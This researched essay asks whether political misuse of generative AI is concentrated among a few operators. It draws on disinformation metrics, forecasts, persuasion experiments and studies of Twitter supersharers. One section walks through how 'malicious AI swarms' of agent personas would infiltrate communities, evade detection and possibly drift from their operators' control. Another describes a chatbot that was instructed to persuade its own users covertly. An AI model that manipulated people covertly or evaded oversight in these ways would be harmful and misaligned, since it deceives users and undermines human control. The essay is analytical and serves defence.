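# Are the harms of AI-generated political content concentrated in a few actors, and what would that mean for defence?

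## What it means for political misuse of AI to be concentrated

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. People misuse it in politics when they make fake photographs of candidates, invented news reports, or large numbers of fake social media profiles. Several research groups have measured this material and often find that a small share of accounts or organisations produces most of what they observe. They call such misuse concentrated. Misuse is diffuse when very many unconnected people each contribute a little.

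How concentrated the harm is affects which defences work. Banning fifty accounts solves most of a platform's problem if those accounts did most of the harm, but it has little effect if the harm came from half a million people who made one fake each. A safeguard on every user, such as an image model that refuses to draw real politicians, would stop the half million, though it would also block a fair number of satirists. But a well-organised team can get around it by switching to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer seeing what they do with it.

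### Five levels

An influence operation is an organised attempt to shift opinion or political outcomes, usually while hiding who is behind it. The operator is the person, company or state body that runs it. An account is a single profile on a platform, and one operator may control many. Accounts post items, people see some of them, and a few of those people may change what they believe or do. A claim that misuse is concentrated can therefore refer to operators, accounts, items produced, audience exposure or harm, and concentration at one level is weak evidence of concentration at the next.

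In a hypothetical case, one operator runs 1,000 accounts on a single platform. Each account posts 100 AI-written messages in a month, for a total of 100,000. The messages get two million views, 1.8 million of them on posts from just 20 accounts. Nearly all the viewers already agreed with the message.

Control is completely concentrated, since one actor ran all 1,000 accounts, but a researcher who cannot see who controls the accounts might count a thousand actors. Posts are not concentrated, because the busiest 2% of accounts made exactly 2% of them. Views are extremely concentrated, with 2% of accounts receiving 90%. How concentrated the harm is remains unknown. If harm means changed votes, there may be almost none, and what there is could come from one of the 980 obscure accounts that spent the month chatting with undecided voters in a neighbourhood group. Banning the 20 popular accounts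 would remove 90% of the views, 2% of the posts and possibly none of the harm, and the operator would still have 980 accounts.

Real counts have the same problem. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, found a single ChatGPT account tied to a campaign against Chinese critics, which OpenAI considered "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained". In a tally of misused ChatGPT accounts, that campaign counts as one, the same as a student who made one fake photograph.

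### Top shares and the Pareto formula

Concentration is usually measured by the top share, the fraction of a total that comes from the most active p percent of actors. For example, the top 1% of accounts might post 60% of the items. The top share can be read off the Lorenz curve, which economists use to describe the distribution of wealth. For posts, the curve ranks accounts from least to most active and plots the cumulative share of posts against the cumulative share of accounts. If every account posts equally, the curve is a straight diagonal. The more unequal the posting, the further the curve sags below the diagonal, until it is nearly flat for most of its length and rises steeply at the end. The top 1% share is how much the curve rises over the last 1% of accounts.

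The share of posts made by the most active accounts doesn't show how posts are distributed among those accounts. If the top 10% of accounts made 80% of the posts, a single account might have made 70% of all posts, or everyone in the top 10% might have posted at about the same rate. A moderator could fix the problem with one ban in the first case but would need thousands in the second.

A mathematical shortcut fills in the whole curve from one number, if the data follow a Pareto distribution, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. In such a distribution the fraction of accounts with more than x posts is

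p = (m/x)^a

where m is the smallest number of posts and a says how quickly the busy accounts thin out. A low a means a long tail of hyperactive accounts. The share of all posts that those accounts made comes to (m/x)^(a−1). Eliminating x from the two expressions gives

top share = p^(1−1/a)

which holds only when a is greater than 1. Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, derives the same result with an exponent that is larger than a by one.

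If there are 1,000 accounts and a is 1.5, then 1−1/a is one third, and the top share is the cube root of p. The busiest 125 accounts, one eighth of the total, therefore made half the posts, the busiest eight made a fifth, and the single busiest made about a tenth. The 80/20 rule, under which a fifth of the actors account for four fifths of the total, needs an a of about 1.16. As a falls towards 1, a handful of accounts make almost all the posts, and at 1 or below the total depends mostly on how much the single busiest account posts.

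The formula is useful for intuition but risky as evidence. Newman points out that few real distributions follow a power law over their whole range, and that they tend to depart from it at small values, which here are the many people who post once or twice. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) adds that figures computed from an assumed Pareto law can fit the data worse than the law itself does when tested directly. A study that has the posts should therefore measure concentration by counting them.

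### Percent of whom?

The share of AI-made content attributed to the top few percent of users depends on which users are counted. Researchers can count at least three groups: all users, all users who posted, or only those who shared at least one AI-made item. This choice can change the headline figure by a factor of thirty or more, even when the accounts and pictures are the same.

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, studied posts about the US presidential election from July to September 2024 and found that 10% of "image sharers" accounted for 80% of the AI-generated images. Of the roughly 3.1 million accounts in their data, 379,025 shared at least one image of any kind, and 88,045 shared at least one that the detector classified as AI-generated. A reader could easily take the 10% to be a tenth of the 88,045.

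The paper's totals show that the 10% cannot be a tenth of the 88,045 accounts that shared an AI-generated image. The detector classified about 2.2 million images and judged 12% of them, or roughly 275,000, to be AI-generated. If a tenth of the 88,045 accounts had shared 80% of those, the other 79,000 would have had only 55,000 images left between them, yet every account in the group shared at least one. The 10% must be a tenth of everyone who posted an image, or about 38,000 accounts. Those accounts are 1.2% of all accounts in the data and 10% of the image posters, but they are 43% of the accounts that shared any AI image, so sharing within that last group hardly looks concentrated.

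Chen and colleagues compare their result with an earlier finding that 0.1% of Twitter users shared about 80% of fake news, and conclude that the sharing of AI content is less skewed. They may be right, but using 1.2% instead of 10% shrinks the gap with the earlier 0.1% from a hundredfold to about twelvefold. Even 1.2% is too high for a fair comparison, because the data leave out X users who never posted about the election.

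### The h-index and the Breakout Scale

Counting an account's posts gives an ignored message the same weight as a viral one. Several studies therefore use the h-index, a measure designed to rank scholars by their citations, to find accounts whose posts other people reshare. An account's h-index is the largest number h for which it has h posts of the relevant kind with at least h reshares each. If an account has five such posts, with 50, 9, 4, 3 and 1 reshares, its h-index is 3, because it has three posts with at least three reshares each but not four with at least four.

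DeVerna, Aiyappa and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying and characterizing superspreaders of low-credibility content on Twitter*, put the index to a practical test. They took links to 738 websites that fact-checkers had listed as untrustworthy, ranked the accounts that posted them in January and February 2020, and then deleted the top-ranked accounts from the record of the following eight months. Deleting ten accounts by h-index took away 34.6% of all retweets of such links. Perfect hindsight would have managed 38.1%. Ranking by number of followers was close to useless, since deleting the ten most-followed accounts removed almost nothing. A plain total of past retweets did about as well as the h-index, at 34.3%. (Those ten accounts were 0.003% of the accounts in the later data, which consist only of people who posted or retweeted such links.)

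The h-index favours accounts that are reshared consistently, so it can miss those with a single viral post. A throwaway account that posts one fake video and gets a million reshares has an h-index of 1, and for election deepfakes this could be the case a defender fears most. The number of superspreaders can also be misread as evidence of concentration. Chen and colleagues give that label to the top 1% of eligible accounts by h-index, which yields 175 for AI text and 128 for AI images. That rule would produce about the same number however evenly the reshares were spread.

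Investigators mostly use the Breakout Scale to rate whole operations. Ben Nimmo, a longtime investigator of influence operations, introduced it in 2020 and explained it with examples in a chapter for the Carnegie Endowment (2022). The rating depends on how many communities and platforms the content has reached. A community is a group of like-minded people with a common source of news, such as a Facebook group. Newspapers and celebrities also count as platforms.

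| Category | How far the content has travelled | One of Nimmo's examples |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, one community | Twitter bots that retweet only each other |
| Two | Several platforms without reaching new communities, or several communities on one platform | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that posted forgeries on over 300 platforms and forums, usually to no response |
| Three | Several platforms and several communities on each | The QAnon conspiracy theory before the mainstream press covered it |
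| Four | Mainstream media report it uncritically | A 2017 *Los Angeles Times* article that embedded two tweets from Russian troll accounts |
| Five | Celebrities or prominent politicians amplify it | UK opposition leader Jeremy Corbyn unveiling leaked documents that Secondary Infektion had planted online |
| Six | It has a direct effect on events, policy or diplomacy, or poses a credible risk of one | Pakistan's government summoning the Swiss ambassador over an event run by the Indian Chronicles operation |

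The invented operator with two million views would be in Category One, because its messages stayed on one platform among people who already agreed. Nimmo makes the same point about hyperpartisan Facebook pages with large, loyal followings. He also advises rating a long campaign moment by moment. Secondary Infektion was in Category Two for nearly all of its run and reached Category Five once, weeks before a British general election, so most of whatever influence it had probably came from one leak.

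AI companies now use the scale to rate their own cases. In *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), OpenAI placed a campaign built around a supposed think tank at the lower end of Category Three, and considered its infrastructure more significant than its small audience.

### Why neither one measures harm

Nimmo says that his scale gauges potential impact, and that measuring actual impact would require later analysis of much larger data sets. The scale's Category Six comes closest to harm, but a credible risk is enough for that rating, which does not measure the size of the effect. EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* (2025) compared six frameworks and found that most do not clearly separate potential impact, which analysts infer from reach and engagement, from effective impact, meaning changed attitudes or actions offline.

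The h-index is an even less direct measure of harm. DeVerna and colleagues judged content by the website it came from, and Chen and colleagues by whether software classified it as AI-generated. An AI picture of a candidate riding a lion can therefore raise an account's h-index as much as a forged confession does.

By design, both measures also miss operations that work by building relationships inside a community. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the Breakout Scale suits campaigns that aim to go viral but fails for these. The paper cites an influence-for-hire service that Anthropic caught using its AI model, Claude, to run fake personas. The neighbourhood-group account in the invented example is an operation of this kind, and AI makes the patient conversation it relies on much cheaper.

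SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) sets the strictest standard, accepting as rigorous evidence of influence only a change in behaviour compared with what would probably have happened without the operation. Few studies attempt anything like this. *Suspended accounts align with the Internet Research Agency misinformation campaign* (2023) describes a study of the 2016 Russian campaign on Twitter that at least tried to connect exposure to its effects. Exposure was heaviest among a small group of users who identified as Republicans, and the researchers found no significant relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. This does not prove the campaign had no effect, but it shows how exposure can be concentrated among people whose views and votes had little room to change.

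### Unequal compared with what?

Nearly all online activity is unevenly distributed. Newman estimated from 1997 data that the top fifth of websites drew about two thirds of all visits, and he reports similarly lopsided patterns for phone calls. So if a few accounts post most of the AI images, that may be only because a few accounts post most of everything. AI content is distinctive if it is more concentrated than ordinary posting by the same population.

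This problem is worse when the content is rare. If 1,000 people post one picture each and ten of the pictures happen to be AI-generated, 1% of the posters account for all the AI pictures, even though nobody did anything unusual. The same thing happens, less starkly, in the data of Chen and colleagues, where only 23% of image posters shared any AI image, so the top 23% account for all of them by definition. A fair test would randomly draw an equal number of ordinary images from the same accounts and calculate the top posters' share of those. If a tenth of the posters again accounted for about 80%, the AI images would be no more concentrated than ordinary ones. Chen and colleagues compare AI content with fake news, which cannot show whether it is more concentrated than ordinary content.

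A moderator might reasonably remove an account that does a lot of damage, whether or not its habits are typical. But if the heaviest sharers of AI content are simply the heaviest posters, banning them also removes a great deal of ordinary speech. DeVerna and colleagues found this problem even among accounts picked for spreading untrustworthy sources. For the median account chosen by h-index, only 7% of the posts with links pointed to a site on the list of untrustworthy sources. For accounts chosen by total retweets, it was 3%.

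## Why many expected mass misuse

The expectation of mass misuse rests on an argument about cost. Convincing fakes used to take money, labour or skill, so few people outside governments and campaigns made them in quantity. Generative AI lowers all three. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. Political text, images and video become nearly free to produce.
2. Making them no longer takes skill, such as fluency in the audience's language.
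3. Many more people therefore take part.
4. The material persuades, because AI can tailor it to each reader.
5. Platforms and fact-checkers cannot keep up.

If all five claims hold, misuse will be spread across many actors. The first two have largely come true. The third doesn't follow from them, because cheap production also helps existing operators expand.

Suppose ten operators each make 1,000 posts a month. With AI, they increase their output to 10,000 each, and a thousand newcomers start making ten posts each. There are now about a hundred times as many propagandists, and the original ten, about 1% of the total, make 91% of the posts. Predictions that many new actors would appear and that a few operators would dominate would both have been right.

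### What the early forecasts said about actors

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, predicted both more attackers and more attacks from existing ones. Their report grew out of a 2017 workshop at Oxford and looked about five years ahead. They reasoned from general properties of AI systems. An efficient system does a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and a scalable one can do the task many more times with more computing power. Because AI software also spreads quickly, efficiency lets more actors carry out a given attack. Scalability lets actors who could already carry it out do so far more often. Both properties make it worthwhile to attack targets that previously weren't worth the effort.

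For politics, Brundage and colleagues expected forged videos of leaders and personalised disinformation for voters in swing districts. They quoted a remark that the ability to influence was now "effectively 'democratized'". But they worried most about a highly concentrated form of misuse, in which authoritarian states use AI to sort through surveillance data that they already collected but could not afford to analyse. Their view of defence was also less pessimistic than the fifth premise. Their forecast applied only if nobody built adequate defences, and they cited spam filters, which a few large companies use to protect nearly everyone.

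A year later, similar worries led OpenAI to hold back a language model. Its *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2, which had learned to write by predicting the next word on millions of web pages. The company withheld the full version for fear of "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale" and published a much smaller one. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training). In May 2019, under what it called staged release, OpenAI published a version with 345 million parameters and gave selected researchers access to the larger ones. It planned to assess the effects of each stage before the next. It released the full model that November.

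OpenAI said technology like GPT-2 was making disinformation campaigns cheaper, but it did not forecast how many people would run them. Withholding the model makes most sense if the danger comes from people who can download a model but not build one. OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2, and a government could hire researchers like them. By May it judged that building something as good as the 345-million-parameter version was "well within the reach of many actors". Withholding the model could therefore delay amateurs for some months but do little to stop governments.

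The most explicit forecast came from *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023), a joint project of OpenAI and research centres at Stanford and Georgetown. It predicted a "larger number and more diverse group of propagandists", since lower costs would attract more actors. It also predicted that firms selling propaganda for hire would become more important, which could leave fewer operators even with more sponsors, because a hundred politicians could hire the same firm.

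People who expected mass misuse cited two individuals as evidence that newcomers could produce political content with AI. A researcher trained a model on posts from the forum 4chan and used it to post more than 30,000 messages there. A medical student submitted AI-written comments to Idaho's consultation on its Medicaid health programme, and volunteers could not tell them from comments by people. Both cases show how little it takes to start. They also show that one person can use AI to produce as much content as many people. If that is typical, AI makes content production more concentrated.

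Goldstein and colleagues also worked out when AI saves an operator money. Let w be the hourly wage, L_h the number of posts a person can write in an hour, L_r the number of AI drafts a person can review in an hour, p the share of drafts good enough to use, and c the computing cost per draft. A human-written post costs w/L_h. To get one usable AI post, the operator has to generate and review 1/p drafts on average, which costs

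(c + w/L_r) / p

If c is negligible, AI is cheaper whenever

L_r/L_h > 1/p

A writer who earns $20 an hour and writes ten posts in that time costs $2 per post. If the same person instead reviews 100 AI-generated drafts an hour and one in five is usable, each usable post costs $1. With current models, nearly every draft is usable, so a post costs about 20 cents, almost all of it for the reviewer's time.

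On those last figures, someone who wants ten posts saves $18, and someone who wants a million saves $1.8 million. The $20 probably never stopped the first person, so cheaper text is worth most to people who already publish on a large scale. With video, the main barrier for amateurs was skill, so newcomers gain much more when that barrier falls.

Agreement among these forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the same people worked on them. Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei co-wrote both the 2018 report and the GPT-2 announcement, and Brundage also attended the workshop that led to the 2023 report.

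### Swarms have many accounts and few controllers

In a later and more alarming forecast, software runs the whole operation. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents (programs that can plan and act by themselves) with five features. The agents keep the same identities and memories over time, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human supervision, and can work across platforms. Older botnets are sets of automated accounts that mostly repeat a script.

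An attack would go roughly like this:

1. An operator sets an objective, such as discrediting an election commission, and creates thousands of personas. A central program synchronises them from time to time, and in between each acts by itself.
2. The agents map who talks to whom on a platform and choose communities that look receptive.
3. The personas join those communities, with realistic photographs, local slang and irregular posting hours.
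4. They try many versions of a message, see which get a response and pass the winners on. Schroeder and colleagues imagine millions of these small tests.
5. They stay, possibly for years. Members of the community keep meeting the same opinion from what look like independent neighbours, and since people judge what is normal partly by what their peers seem to think, some adopt it.

The last step does harm because the personas appear to be independent when they aren't. A crowd can judge better than an expert if its members form their opinions separately, but a thousand personas run by one controller add only one opinion, however much they post.

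A swarm's many accounts make the misuse look diffuse, but one actor or a handful may control them all. "A single adversary could operate thousands of AI personas," Schroeder and colleagues write, and the invented operator ran 1,000. A careful operator would also spread the posts evenly, because an account that posts far more than the others attracts attention. Investigators usually find coordinated accounts because they behave too much alike, so agents that vary their behaviour are hard to detect. But an investigator who traced the swarm to its operator would have only one actor, or a handful, to deal with.

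The use of AI swarms could still become widespread if thousands of unconnected people bought the software. Schroeder and colleagues point out that private sellers already offer manipulation services at very low prices. They also speculate that the agents might develop their own norms and drift from their instructions, so that the operator would no longer control them.

None of this has yet appeared in full. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), a paper on risks in Africa that draws on some of the same ideas, finds no clear evidence that autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. It describes four levels of AI use. At the first, people use AI to write or translate messages. At the second, they direct a set of distinct synthetic personas. At the third, agents adjust messages and targets with less supervision, and at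 the fourth they also revise the campaign's intermediate goals. The first two levels do not count as swarms.

They expect campaigns that combine people and AI to come first. Models do worse in many African languages than in English, and even grammatical text may not persuade readers who know the local history. So an operator has AI draft and translate many versions of a message, while people who know the place judge which will work. Influencers, activists or commentators abroad then edit the drafts and post them under their own names. The campaign looks like grassroots opinion, and some of the people posting may well believe it. Moderation software has the same language gaps, which also weakens defence.

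Hybrid campaigns need local knowledge and trusted accounts, which remain scarce however easy it becomes to produce text. That should limit how many operators can run a good campaign. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues think the most immediate risk in conflict-affected African states may come from domestic governments and their challengers. But hybrid campaigns complicate bans. If one strategist supplies content to 300 influencers, the campaign has a single operator, but removing the strategist still leaves 300 real people with real followers.

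### The demand-side reply

All these forecasts are based on an increase in supply. *Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) replied that misinformation was not limited by supply, and that fears about its quantity, quality and personalisation were overblown. There is already far more misinformation online than anyone reads. The small minority who consume a lot of it tend to seek it out because they are strongly partisan or distrust mainstream news, and more supply does not create more such people. As for quality, a propagandist could already doctor a photograph or put a false caption on a real one, and the false caption is often enough. A personalised message still has to reach the right person, which takes data and a means of delivery that a text generator doesn't provide.

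Goldstein and colleagues listed four things that an AI-assisted operation needs: a capable model, access to it, a way to distribute the output, and an audience open to the message. Their cost formula, however, covers only the production of posts, so a post that nobody sees still counts as a success.

The two sides interpret the 2016 Russian campaign on Twitter differently. In that campaign, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers found no effect on voters. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues take it as an example of the limits of human labour, which AI could overcome. On the demand-side view, the limit was the audience, and ten times the output would mostly have reached the same 1%. The swarm theorists' best reply is that their AI personas would join conversations people were already having instead of waiting for an audience.

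So far, events have supported the forecasts of greater supply, but on harm they have supported the demand-side argument. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) concluded that the outsized effects predicted for the 2024 elections had not happened and that traditional sources of influence had overshadowed AI. But operators did adopt the technology. At least one state-backed network published more articles after it started using AI, and AI companies have repeatedly caught state operators using their chatbots.

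The 2023 prediction has a good record, but it has gaps. An effect of half a percentage point could decide a close election and still be too small for researchers to detect. In 2023, people mostly worried that propagandists would spread AI text through social media. Now hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, so AI text can reach them without a propagandist spreading it. At the time, Simon wrote in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown* that the aim was not to "dismiss all concerns around the technology".

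### Does AI persuade people?

AI persuades people in conversation, and does so better than human experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities, reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated the policy again. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to debating champions, who chose the policies, prepared for hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

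| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and across all the groups, those that made more claims persuaded more. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. This fits the fourth premise only in part, since the AI persuaded people mainly by giving them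 a lot of information, and there is little sign that tailoring explains the effect.

The AI also increased donations in the last experiment, where participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. It raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity. But the effect of the AI's conversations about policy dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the AI had no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first.

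All these people had agreed to sit through a conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people have not. They built their own chatbot service and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. The other two groups had the normal chatbot, and one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation on the subject at the end.

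Velez and colleagues then analysed support for a payment of $1,500 a month as if it were a ballot measure. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support by 1 percentage point in the intended direction (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), so the true effect could be zero. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9). On a finer scale that combined three questions, the covert effect was just distinguishable from zero and about a tenth the size of the open conversation's effect.

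The covert chatbot had few openings to raise basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added an economics news story and suggested topics to create openings. When it did raise the subject, it wrote a median of 54 words about it per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. Users whose habits gave it more openings saw over twice as many arguments but were no more persuaded. People in the covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

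A determined company might achieve a larger effect. Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions and did not train it to persuade, and the participants knew they were in a study. On the other hand, they chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views, and they paid people to use the service at least ten times a week. They expect smaller effects in a high-profile election. They also argue that outsiders could catch a biased chatbot by regularly asking it the same questions, which makes the fifth premise somewhat less worrying.

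The covert condition tests a very concentrated threat, a chatbot company that quietly steers its own users. An operator with fake accounts can argue openly while hiding who runs them, so the 21 points may be the better guide to what happens once someone engages. Getting people to engage is the hard part. If an operator persuaded one voter in a hundred to have such a conversation, and every conversation worked as well as in the experiment, overall support would move by about 0.2 points. In a country with 100 million voters, the computing for this would be cheap, but the operator would need a million people willing to talk to a stranger.

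This favours actors who already have people's attention. Hackenburg and colleagues note that political content varies far more in how many people see it than in how persuasive it is to each viewer. They suggest that persuasive AI could consolidate influence among large companies, campaigns and states, or among the developers who decide which positions their models generate arguments for. They also suggest that cheap advocacy could instead help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals. Those groups could afford the same persuasive AI as a national campaign, but they would still need to find an audience for it.

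## Fake-news sharing on Twitter in 2016 and 2020

Researchers were measuring who spreads and who receives false political content well before generative AI came into wide use. Much of this work looked at Twitter (now X) during the US elections of 2016 and 2020. The 0.1% figure that Chen and colleagues compared with AI-generated images comes from this work, which also shows how much false content a few people could spread with little more than retweets.

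### Sixteen accounts in 2016

Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019), in *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, set out to study real voters instead of bots and impostors. They took nearly two million voter registration records of people whose names were unique in their state, and searched for Twitter profiles with the same name and location. They matched about 1% of the voters and, after filtering, had a panel of 16,442 accounts. They collected the panel's posts from 1 August to 6 December 2016.

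The researchers classified links by publisher. They defined a fake-news source as a site that looks like a news outlet but lacks the editorial process that would make it reliable. The panel encountered 300 such sites. Earlier researchers and journalists had identified 171 as publishing almost nothing but fabrications, and the team judged the other 129 by hand, starting from sites that Snopes fact-checkers had named as sources of questionable claims. This definition counts a true story on Infowars as fake news but not a false story in a newspaper.

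Links to these fake-news sites made up 6.7% of the political links that the panel shared. Sixteen accounts, 0.1% of the panel, posted 79.8% of the fake-news links. Grinberg and colleagues call these accounts supersharers. The median supersharer tweeted 71 times a day, while the median panel member tweeted about once every ten days.

The 0.1% figure depends on the denominator, as the figure for AI images did. About 3,800 panel members shared any political link, of whom roughly 230 (6%) ever shared one from a fake-news site. The 16 supersharers are 7% of that smaller group. The equivalent figure for AI images was 43%, so fake news was still more concentrated, but by a factor of six rather than a hundred.

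Fake-news sharing was also more concentrated than ordinary posting. Grinberg and colleagues drew thousands of random sets of other websites, including political sites with similar numbers of shares, and calculated how unequally the panel shared each set. Fake news was more concentrated than 99.45% of them. Even so, the supersharers posted heavily about politics in general. They posted a quarter of all the panel's political links, and about four fifths of those led to sites not on the list.

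A limit on posting would therefore remove other political links as well as fake news. In a simulation, capping each account at 20 political links per day removed 32% of the fake-news links and 13% of the other political links. Nearly all the removed links came from the 38 accounts that shared the most political links, so other users would hardly have noticed the cap.

The audience was concentrated too, with 1% of the panel receiving 80% of the fake-news exposures. An exposure here is any such post by an account the person follows, whether or not they looked at it, which probably exaggerates the concentration. The median supersharer's feed carried about 8,900 links a day to political stories from other sites, and looking at each for five seconds would take more than 12 hours. The 16 supersharers, who shared most of the fake news, also received 32% of all exposures to it. Panel members other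 than the heaviest sharers and recipients averaged 204 exposures in the last month of the campaign, and Grinberg and colleagues estimate that they saw about ten.

### Two thousand people in 2020

Sixteen accounts are too few to say much about who supersharers are. Grinberg and colleagues guessed that many were cyborgs, people who use software to do some of their posting. *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg, 2024) repeated the analysis with 664,391 registered voters who were active from August to November 2020. In this panel, 2,107 people (0.3%) posted 80% of the links to fake-news sites.

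| | Supersharers | Heaviest sharers of other political news | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political links per day | 15.9 | 5.0 | 0.3 |
| Fake-news links per day | 2.8 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Retweets as a share of tweets | 74.7% | 59.9% | 32.7% |
| Women | 59% | 52% | 50% |

The average supersharer was 58 years old, 17 years older than the average panel member, and 64% were registered Republicans. Women were overrepresented only among Republican supersharers. Supersharers were also overrepresented in Florida, Arizona and Texas.

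Most supersharers do not seem to have used automation. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues combined bot-detection software with manual checks and concluded that at most 7.1% were bots. The supersharers posted at the same times of day as other people, in sessions of similar length, and were no more likely to use apps that support automatic posting. More sophisticated software could have escaped these checks, but the simpler explanation is that they retweeted manually.

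This fits the demand-side argument, since retweeting was already free and supersharers were hardly short of material.

In the panel, 5.2% of voters followed at least one supersharer. Supersharers supplied 24.4% of the fake news available to their average follower, and 11.3% of followers had them as their only source of it. The true figures are probably higher, because panel members could also follow supersharers outside the panel.

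*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) estimates that about 51 million American adults used Twitter in 2016, and 71% of users in a Pew survey that year said they were registered to vote. If the 2020 panel is typical of those voters, its small percentage of supersharers corresponds to more than 100,000 people nationwide. A platform could slow them down by limiting retweets, but banning 100,000 real voters, most of whose political links don't go to fake-news sites, would be much harder to justify than banning 16 accounts.

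### The accounts that write the posts

Retweeters need something to retweet, and far fewer accounts supply it. DeVerna and colleagues counted these originators when they found that ten accounts were behind a third of all retweets of links to untrustworthy sites. Twitter's data credit every retweet to whoever wrote the original post, so a person who only retweets scores zero on this measure, however active they are. Each account's share of the total is

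M = retweets of the account's posts with such links / all retweets of posts with such links

and the simulated removal of a group of accounts subtracts the sum of their shares.

The top 1,000 accounts in the January and February rankings were responsible for 73% to 78% of the later retweets, depending on the ranking method. The best 1,000 accounts chosen in hindsight would have accounted for 81%. Removing more accounts would have had much less effect per account, and removing all 47,012 that had posted such a link in the first two months would still have left about 13% of the retweets. Ranking accounts by how much they resembled bots worked worst, since most of the content remained even after more than 2,000 of them were removed. Bots may have amplified posts, but they rarely originated the successful ones. More recently, *Predicting, Evaluating, and Explaining Top Misinformation Spreaders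 via Archetypal User Behavior* (2026) also found that a small number of content creators dominate the top of the rankings. The paper distinguishes them from amplifiers, who post little of their own and mainly reshare, as most supersharers do.

The simulation assumes that people who would have retweeted a deleted post do nothing instead. Someone who retweets dozens of posts a day would more likely find another to retweet, so a real ban on the ten accounts would probably achieve less than a 34% reduction, though only actual bans can show how much less.

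DeVerna and colleagues also looked at who the originators were, combining the top accounts from their two best rankings into a list of 250. Twitter had already suspended 111 of these. About half of the active accounts they could classify were political. These were mostly anonymous partisans but also included well-known pundits. Many of the other accounts belonged to untrustworthy outlets or their staff. The list includes the TV host Sean Hannity, Donald Trump Jr. and the official accounts of both major parties. Among the political accounts, 49 of 54 were conservative.

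About a fifth of the 250 were verified, meaning Twitter had confirmed the identity of a prominent user, but only 3% of the suspended accounts were. DeVerna and colleagues suspect that Twitter was lenient with famous people. Famous people may also have broken fewer of the rules that lead to suspension, since linking to an untrustworthy site was not in itself an offence. Either way, the originators are few enough to deal with one by one, but banning some of them would be politically very difficult.

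### The audience for Russian accounts

The Internet Research Agency, an organisation closely linked to the Russian government, ran the 2016 Russian campaign on Twitter through accounts that posed as Americans. Eady and colleagues found that 1% of users saw 70% of the campaign's content, and that exposure had no detectable relationship with attitudes or votes. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,496 people several times during the campaign, with permission to look at their Twitter accounts, and the researchers collected everything posted by the accounts those people followed.

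The 1% was about 15 people, and the top 10% received 98% of the exposures to Russian accounts. By comparison, the top 1% received 24% of the exposures to posts from national news media and 37% of those to posts from politicians. The supply was even more concentrated, as one operator ran the Russian accounts and 1% of them accounted for 89% of the exposures.

Eady and colleagues estimate that 32 million Americans had at least one Russian post in their feeds over eight months, but in the last month of the campaign the median respondent had none in any given week. The average respondent had about four a day, compared with 106 posts from national news media and 35 from politicians. By election day, 75% to 80% of exposure to Russian posts came through retweets, mainly by ordinary accounts that people followed.

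Eady and colleagues looked for effects by comparing each person's views in April with their views just before the election, and then with their vote. They estimated that exposure was associated with a change of −0.18 percentage points in Trump's vote (90% interval −1.15 to 0.78). They could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations for 17 of 18 measures of opinion and perceived polarisation.

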